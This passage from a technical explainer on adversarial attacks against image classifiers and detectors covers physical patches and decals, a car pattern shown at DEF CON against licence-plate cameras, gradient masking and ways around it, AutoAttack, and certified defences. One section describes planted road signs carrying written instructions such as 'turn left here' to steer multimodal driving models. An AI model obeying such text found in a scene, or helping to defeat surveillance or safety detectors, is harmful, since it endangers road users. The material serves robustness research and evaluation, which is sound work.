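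Memory can't explain all the failures. All six stop-sign attacks on the car without it failed, and the only car that any attack fooled has it. Poor transfer from the substitute models must account for at least some of the failures. The researchers didn't test attacks that turn one sign into another. They expect the outcome of such attacks to depend on whether a later detection replaces the one in memory.

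### Separating the pattern from the object that carries it

A sticker with any pattern can make a sign harder to recognise by covering part of it. Wang and colleagues checked that every car recognised the unaltered signs in every run, but they report no test with ordinary stickers of the same size. We therefore can't tell from their two successes how much the computed pattern contributed.

Shrestha and colleagues included such a control in their simulated tests of vehicle-roof decals. They placed an unoptimised decal with ordinary cargo markings on the same vehicles, at the same size, and counted how often it caused a failure. The table shows the results of one optimisation run with printable colours.

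| Model | Failures with the optimised decal | Failures with the ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIPSeg, prompted with "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The ordinary decal accounts for about two fifths to nine tenths of the apparent success on the four detectors, and for three quarters on CLIPSeg. The pattern itself has a large effect only on the first two models, and DeepLabv3-R101 found just 27% of the vehicles in unaltered pictures. The success rates exclude vehicles that a model misses anyway, so DeepLabv3-R101's 76.8% success rate applies only to that 27%.

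Covering part of an object can also help a model. A plain grey square on the roof of a box truck made SegFormer-B0 outline the truck more accurately in 96% of the pictures, apparently because the bare roof had few visual features for the model to use.

### Many viewpoints

Physical tests are also limited because each photograph shows a patch from only one position. To test more positions, Yuan and Zhang photograph a real scene without the patch, reconstruct it in three dimensions, attach the patch to an object in the reconstruction, and render the result from 2,457 viewpoints. They do this for 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. For attacks that only need to cause an error or a missed detection, they subtract the scene's failure rate without a patch from its failure rate with one. This removes failures caused by an awkward viewpoint, but not those caused by the patch covering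 part of the object. To remove those, they would also need to test an ordinary patch.

The researchers checked the renderings against their photographs of printed patches on seven objects. The patches forced the chosen label in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the matching renderings, compared with 51.72% when the researchers pasted the patch into the picture as a flat overlay. Patches seen close up from a steep angle almost always failed in both the photographs and the renderings, but the overlay did not reproduce this failure.

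The overall match is close partly because errors cancel out. Beyond 3 metres and nearly head-on, the printed patches worked 24.7% of the time and the rendered ones 42.2%, but at some shorter distances the renderings underestimated the printed patches' success. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on their results for near and medium distances. The driving results are less certain than the overall match suggests, because drivers usually see road signs from well beyond 3 metres and because the check used a classifier while the driving scenes tested detectors.

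As the view changed, the patches lost their effect faster in the driving scenes than on everyday objects. The loss also depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and moving one way makes the sign more oblique. The two detectors stopped and resumed detecting the sign at different viewpoints, so success against one detector from one position is weak evidence of success against the other. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

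Attacks can rank differently in physical tests than in digital images. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. In digital images, the strips were the most effective design, lowering the detector's score for the presence of an object by 85.51% on average. In physical tests, the roof patch did better, which the researchers attribute to its more consistent visibility. Training the patches on simulated weather did not reliably help. A detector may still report a car whose score has fallen.

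### What a run of failures can rule out

When every attempt fails, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If an attack works with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For the 21 failed attempts with the printed decals of Shrestha and colleagues, this gives an upper bound of 13.3%, so the true success rate could still match the 12.1% found in simulation. Even that bound is probably too low, because the 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven camera positions, under different lighting, and attempts from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only seven independent attempts, and the bound would be 35%. The researchers suggest that a clear answer would take about a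 hundred pairs.

They left three other pairs out of the calculation because the camera was closer than in any simulated view. The detector found the unaltered vehicle in two of those, and the decal hid it in one. That single success fits the simulation result that the decals work best from low altitude, but it is not enough to estimate a rate.

### The patterned car at DEF CON

Public demonstrations rarely come with controls or bounds. In August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen presented a Toyota covered in a computer-generated pattern, which he had driven past a Flock Safety licence-plate camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He also said that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection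 algorithms he had tried.

The Czech report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (Centrum.cz) says Swearingen's project acknowledges that no single pattern yet reliably fools all 11 algorithms. The two statements are compatible if different patterns defeat different algorithms, but a car can display only one pattern at a time. Centrum.cz adds that the public evidence at the time consisted of one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) found little technical detail in the project's material.

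A video released in September by Donut Media, the motoring channel that helped to cover the car, showed more mixed results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the bare car with high confidence and still detected it with the pattern on its body. At times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered more of the car.

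The demonstration used the bare car as a baseline, but Carscoops mentions no test with a plain covering over the same area. That control is especially important here because the attack succeeded only with the extra covering. The reports also give no success rate over repeated passes, distances, angles or lighting conditions. If the camera missed the fully covered car on a single pass, the true success rate could be as low as 5%. The test is reasonable evidence that a heavily covered car can escape detection by one camera at least once, but very weak evidence that the computed pattern was the reason.

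### Signs with readable instructions

Some newer systems for cars and robots use multimodal models, which can read text in the camera picture. Someone could put up a sign with an instruction such as "turn left here" to try to control the model. A model that obeys may have read the sign perfectly, but it mistakes words in the scene for a command from its operator. The sign isn't an adversarial perturbation as defined here, because a perturbation makes a model misperceive what is in front of the camera.

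Printing and distance are also less of an obstacle, because lettering on signs is designed to be legible from far away. Training a model to resist small pixel changes wouldn't obviously help, since the model still needs to read real signs and determine which ones to follow. The two methods can overlap if an attacker also computes the colours or lettering that make a model most likely to comply. A test of whether the words are responsible would need a second sign of the same size and style whose text gives no instruction.

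## When a failed attack shows robustness

Attacks on image files avoid the printers, angles and small samples that make physical tests hard to interpret. They can still fail either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one. A single adversarial example within the budget shows that the classifier isn't robust on that image, however the attacker found it. But a failure shows robustness only if the search would have found an adversarial example had one existed. With the earlier two-pixel image, PGD on the margin loss fails from x with a budget of 0.2, even though B's region is within reach.

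### Gradient masking

Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 and then computes its logits as before. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM leaves the image at (0.5, 0.5). PGD stays at its random starting point, and with a budget of 0.2 that point is in B's region less than 5% of the time. An experimenter relying on these attacks would call the classifier robust, even though (0.7, 0.7) still gets the label B. Rounding raises the smallest successful budget only from 0.143 to about 0.15.

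This is gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer help the attacker but adversarial examples still exist. The attacker can get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which here means rounding the image when computing the logits but computing the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. The attacker then gets the old gradient, (0.21, 0.72), and FGSM reaches (0.7, 0.7). Square Attack also works because it needs no gradients.

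*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls defences that cause masking "obfuscated gradients" and finds three types, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. BPDA is the usual answer.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the image. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in Expectation over Transformation.
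- Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output. If each pass halves the gradient, 50 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The attacker can replace the loop with a simpler function that has a usable gradient.

The paper examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All were meant to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly.

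Five warning signs became a popular checklist for gradient masking: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget doesn't help the attacker, and an unlimited budget still doesn't give 100% success. The last is the easiest to justify, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with a different one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the checklist as a sufficient test, because a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because of poor gradients.

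### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. After 2018, researchers who proposed defences were expected to test them against adaptive attacks, and many did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all. The researchers who proposed these defences had all attempted an adaptive evaluation.

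No single attack strategy would have worked against all of the defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defence. If so, how much a failed attack tells us about robustness depends partly on who tried and how hard, which is difficult to express as a number. The people who build a defence also have little incentive to look for a better attack once their own has failed.

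### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big],$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and 𝔼 for the average over training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the first section. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, applied to the images that the attack produces. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results.

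For the two-pixel image with a budget of 0.2, the inner attack finds (0.7, 0.7), where the loss is 1.11. Training could then change the constant in B's logit from −4.5 to −5. This would lower the worst loss within the budget to 0.90, and every image in that range would get the label A. But it would also move the boundary away from class A and into class B, so a real picture of class B at (0.75, 0.65), which the old classifier labelled correctly, would now get the label A.

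PGD solves the inner maximization problem only approximately, so training can lower the loss in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the images, or it can reshape the loss so that PGD no longer finds the adversarial examples that remain. Testing with the same attack used in training doesn't show which of these happened.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

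| Part | How it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 steps, any wrong label | standard loss; works best against randomised defences |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | models whose confidence masks the gradient |
| FAB | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | looks for the smallest change instead of the highest loss |
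| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | uses no gradients at all |

APGD replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that adapts to the attack's progress. The first step size is twice the budget, so the search begins by crossing the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, APGD on cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32.

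The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the problem of scale. If π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the loss stays the same. For the two-pixel image, the loss is −0.4/1 = −0.4 before and after the multiplication, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero afterwards.

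This untargeted version would still fail on the two-pixel image. Lowering B's logit raises the loss by enlarging the denominator, so the attack darkens both pixels and moves away from B. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which puts the logit of a chosen wrong class in the numerator and includes the fourth-highest logit in the denominator, so it needs at least four classes.

The case for combining different attacks is clearest on models where one attack fails badly. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences under attack, with perturbation budgets of about 8/255.

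| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Makers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Controlling neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
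| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any image. That network keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. The gradient-free Square Attack works best against it. Attacking the level-set model with the cross-entropy loss alone would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

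Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the developers reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

Some researchers now run a smaller evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was ineffective against the models tested, and uses a quarter of the test images. FAB does add very little on well-behaved networks, but it is meant to catch the others, and nobody knows beforehand which those are.

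An attack can also fail because of a fault in its code. *AttackBench* compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, and gives each the same number of passes through the network. Papers that introduce attacks seldom equalize the number of passes, which helps explain why each new attack beats earlier ones. The benchmark scores an attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest found by any tested attack, because the true minimum for a deep network is unknown. Only a few attacks did consistently well, and several implementations had faults that kept them from finding better solutions or from running at all. If a library version of a well-known attack fails, a researcher should therefore test it on an undefended model before taking the failure as evidence of robustness.

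### The best-known figures

RobustBench ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them, starting from AutoAttack's result. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, restrict entries to models that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. Defences that break these rules, they argue, often only hinder gradient attacks. The leaders under L-infinity limits in spring 2026 were:

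| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Best-known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary network scores 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these budgets. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scores 44.04%, so the record has risen by almost 30 points. Much of the improvement came with larger networks and more data, and the leading CIFAR-10 model was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the same leading CIFAR models in June 2026. The newest model on the list dates from 2024, so the list may lag behind current research.

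A defence called MeanSparse would lead on all three datasets if AutoAttack results alone decided the ranking. It modifies an adversarially trained network after training to remove small variations of an internal feature around its average. Like rounding, this makes the function flat in places and removes the gradient there. RobustBench also gives results for APGD with BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the added operation were smoother than it is.

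| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

For ImageNet, the network in the second column is presumably the one that MeanSparse modified. On CIFAR-100, the standard test showed a gain of about two points, but the adapted attack showed a small loss. The same happened in the other three rows. MeanSparse meets all three entry rules, so the rules and AutoAttack together still fail to detect some masking.

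The CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% may also be too high. It is AutoAttack's own figure, and no one has submitted a lower one. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks such as MultiTargeted and MALT have lowered AutoAttack's result by at most 0.13 points. The larger reductions were all for models with unusual components. Perturbations transferred from a related network lowered one such model from 71.28% to 64.20%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack helped to lower the k-winners-take-all network from 18.50% to 7.40%. The record holder has no such added component, so 73.71% is probably close to the lowest figure that current attacks can reach. The model's true robust accuracy could still be lower, because all these attacks search in similar ways.

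### Can AI agents find the missing attack?

Adapting an attack to a defence takes an expert's time, which is one reason most defences never face a serious attempt. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models can do the work. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written in the style of homework exercises but only 37% of real ones, whose research code is messier. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code:

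| Model | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |

Breaking even 37% of the real defences is some evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated, although it doesn't show that agents can replace experts. An agent's failure to break the other 63% doesn't show that those defences are robust, because another attack might still succeed.

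These figures are old by the standards of AI agents. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover only models from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models. The nearest evidence is *Claudini* (2026), which studied attacks on language models. Agents that could read and modify existing attack code devised algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier methods, but they did much worse without that code. Current agents would probably break well over 37% of the real defences, and rerunning the benchmark would be an easy way to check.

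### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on defences usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The fairest version uses only models whose exact architecture has a known accuracy under ordinary training. The last column compares all the models with the best ordinary classifier of any design.

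| Dataset and limit | Exact matches | Mean gap to the same architecture | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points | −29.5 points |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models are often larger or of a newer design. Comparing models of the same architecture may understate the loss, since the ordinary figures often come from older training recipes and some of the robust models had extra data. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models come closer to ordinary accuracy, at 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, but the ten most robust CIFAR-100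 models are still 21.2 points behind.

Bunzel ranks robustness by AutoAttack alone and therefore names MeanSparse the most robust model on each dataset. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has at most 64% accuracy without an attack, but their average in the tables is 87.49%, which is consistent with RobustBench's entries.

### What a proof adds

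A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's label for an image, so it provides a lower bound of the kind described earlier. The two-pixel image has a certificate for an L-infinity budget of 0.1, because no perturbation within that budget can raise B's logit or C's above −0.3.

For a deep network, a simple method computes the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, layer by layer. These bounds grow loose because the method treats the units separately. Suppose that one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The sum is 2x₁, so if each input can change by at most 0.1, the sum can change by at most 0.2. But each intermediate value can also change by 0.2, so the method gives a bound of 0.4. Over many layers, the bounds can become too loose to certify even an image whose label no perturbation within the budget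 would change. Like a failed attack, a failed proof therefore doesn't settle whether such a perturbation exists.

Some researchers train networks to keep the bounds tight. One such CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two, and only 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. An MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests has a similarly narrow range, from 93.32% to 93.96% at a budget of 0.3.

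The guarantee on CIFAR-10 comes with low accuracy, since that model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The record holder is almost certainly more robust. The certified model would beat it only if the record holder's 73.71% were more than 41 points too high, and no correction to an AutoAttack result on the CIFAR-10 list has been close to that large.

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

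$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Since p comes from a finite sample, the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Randomness usually makes a defence harder to evaluate, but here it is what makes the proof possible.

A certificate covers only a specified norm and radius, and it does not establish that the label is correct. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which exceeds the certified limit with a change that people still can't see. The altered image lies so far inside the region for a wrong label that the certification method certifies that label. The certificate is mathematically valid, because small changes to the altered image would not change its label, but it does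 not show that the image is free of tampering.

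## Why small perturbations change the label

Attacks and proofs can measure how close an image is to a wrong label, but neither explains why the distance is so short. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks are too nonlinear. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), their idea was that the nonlinearity leaves small pockets of wrong labels that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds. Such pockets would explain why random noise does so little harm. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that pockets don't explain why the same image fools separately trained networks, often into giving the same wrong label. They also found that an image kept its wrong label over a wide range of distances in the FGSM direction, which doesn't fit with small pockets.

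### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation, that networks are too linear. Designers prefer units such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train. But a linear score adds up the effects of all the pixel changes, so thousands of invisible changes can alter it substantially, as in the calculation behind FGSM.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that small perturbations change the label because classifiers behave almost linearly. Its main evidence is that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) assumes linearity and works. The attack doesn't require a deep network, since a linear classifier with no hidden layers mislabelled 99.9% of MNIST digits at a perturbation budget of 0.25. The paper compares these results with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly nonlinear and responds only near a learned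 centre. The RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The paper counts this low confidence as resistance, but an attacker who only needs a different label would still succeed more than half the time.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the pieces along a straight line from an image can be counted. The image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. Robustness was also strongly associated with linearity, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. If linearity itself caused the vulnerability, more linear networks should instead be less robust.

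A weaker version of the linearity explanation still holds. If a score rises steeply, a small change to the image can push it across the decision boundary, whether the rise is exactly linear or slightly curved. But a nearly linear network can also have gentle slopes, which make it robust. Linearity therefore explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training produces steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people.

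The explanation based on high dimensions has a similar gap. With four times as many pixels, an attacker can move a linear score four times as far, but the ordinary difference between two classes also moves the score four times as far if it is spread over all the pixels.

### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation in 2016, which the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes. They showed that some linear classifiers are not sensitive to adversarial perturbations, so linearity alone can't be the cause. In their account, the decision boundary is tilted and passes close to the images, and adversarial perturbations follow directions in which real images hardly vary.

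Suppose the second pixel is exactly 0.5 in every training picture for the two-pixel classifier. The three formulas below for B's logit then give the same value on every training picture.

| B's logit | First pixel value at which the label changes (second pixel at 0.5) | Shortest L2 change from (0.5, 0.5) to B |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ − 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.5 | 0.833 | 0.2 |
| 3x₁ + 30x₂ − 17.5 | 0.833 | 0.033 |

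These classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but the last is ten times easier to attack than the first. Tanay and Griffin regard a strong tilt as a kind of overfitting, which regularisation can reduce. In this example, a penalty on large weights would favour the first formula.

In Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model (2021), a curved version of the same idea, the decision boundary runs close to the surface on which real images lie. It has dimples that keep each image on its correct side, but they are shallow, so a short step off the surface changes the label.

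Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on two small networks offer some support for both accounts. Adversarial perturbations lay mostly within a set of directions in which real images differ from each other less than chance would predict. However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites earlier work that also found adversarial examples on the surface of natural images. Overfitting also does not easily explain why perturbations made for one network fool others. If the tilt came from accidents of one training run, it should differ in another network, and the same perturbation would rarely work on both.

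### Geometry that would defeat any classifier

Better training could reduce a tilt, but some researchers argue that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Their arguments rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half the space. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of geometry to points on concentric spheres, and Shafahi and colleagues (2018) applied it to images.

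Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate Shafahi's theorem. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to less than half of all possible images. Then a random image from that class either already has a wrong label or lies within an L2 distance ε of one, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

U is the highest density of the class's images, and it equals 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible images. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, an L2 distance of 1 changes a typical colour value by only two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale. The theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so if real images met this condition, better training wouldn't help.

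Real images are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class of food photographs at 96 × 96 pixels. The average volume was about e^(−2.27n), where n is the number of pixel values (27,648), so U is at least e^(2.27n). With U that large, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change a typical value by about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas their attacks needed less than 0.03. Their volume estimate is probably too small because they built each class from altered copies of a few hundred photographs, but the 2.27 in the exponent would have to be about 800 times too large for the theorem to apply at 0.03.

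One MNIST network mentioned earlier is provably robust on most digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, so small perturbations do not change the label for every network and every image.

Yet larger pictures were easier to attack when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at four sizes. For the most robust network at each size, the table converts their results into the typical change per colour value, in storage steps, that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images.

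| Pictures | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated scenes | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Dimension alone doesn't explain this trend. If a network shrank every picture to 64 × 64 by averaging neighbouring pixels, an attacker would need the same typical change at every size. The networks trained on larger pictures probably use fine detail, which is easier to overwrite. The fall is steepest for the AI-generated scenes, where the task is to identify which image generator made the picture, so the evidence is likely to be faint.

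### What human vision proves

People classify adversarially perturbed pictures without difficulty. In *A decade of adversarial examples*, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) argue that this proves the task can be solved robustly. They reason that some function must map the pictures to stable, correct labels, and that a large enough network could approximate it. In their view, the networks in use are undertrained or trained in the wrong way.

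Their premise is too strong as stated, since perturbations of 25/255 have reliably misled people on small photographs. At 8/255 the premise is more plausible, but the test is weak. Salvatore and colleagues write only that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people, which leaves open whether others might. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so attacks on people have to rely on perturbations transferred from networks, and a failed transfer attack is poor evidence of robustness. Human vision therefore gives good reason to think that a much more robust classifier is possible, but people may still have adversarial examples of their own.

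### Regions that reach almost every image

Salvatore and colleagues keep the idea that high dimensions are to blame, but apply it to the regions that a network assigns to each class. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as all the inputs to which the network gives that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence is high enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

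$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. Equal variance in d directions and none in the rest gives d.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region assigned to one class had an estimated dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. For an ImageNet network, the estimate was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real pictures. A region that extends in almost every direction should pass close to almost every point. In a simplified model with D pixel values and a d-dimensional region, the missing dimensions add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. With D = 3,072, that is about 510 for d = 10 and only 2 for d = 3,060.

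Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, and random points lay further from those networks' class regions. The most robust networks had ratios of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

Two features of the method weaken the conclusion that dimension is the cause. First, the search starts from noise that already varies in every direction. If a confident wrong answer is nearby, the sample is still almost pure noise, which is enough to make its ratio high. The high ratio may therefore be a consequence of short distances rather than their cause. In the control on CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom", which fits this reading. Second, the comparison with people is uneven. It compares every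 input that a network assigns to a class with only the natural pictures of that class, although people also recognise a dog through a little noise in any direction.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the perturbation often exploits real information, whereas the accounts so far treat it as exploiting some fault in the network. Networks learn any pattern that predicts the label, and some of these patterns are too faint for people to notice and easy for an attacker to reverse.

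They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

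For example, suppose that the class shifts each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01, up or down in a fixed pattern for one class and in the reverse pattern for the other. Each value also varies independently by about 0.1, so a single pixel is weak evidence of the class. Flipping the signs to match the pattern and averaging all the values reduces this variation to 0.001, a tenth of the shift, so the average predicts the label almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each value by just over 0.02, or about five storage steps, can reverse the pattern.

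To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

1. Take each training picture and choose a target label for it.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network give that label.
3. Store the altered picture under the target label. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the wrong label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

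In one version, the targets were random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting the new labels. In the other, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label. The visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would be wrong on every test picture.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
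|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

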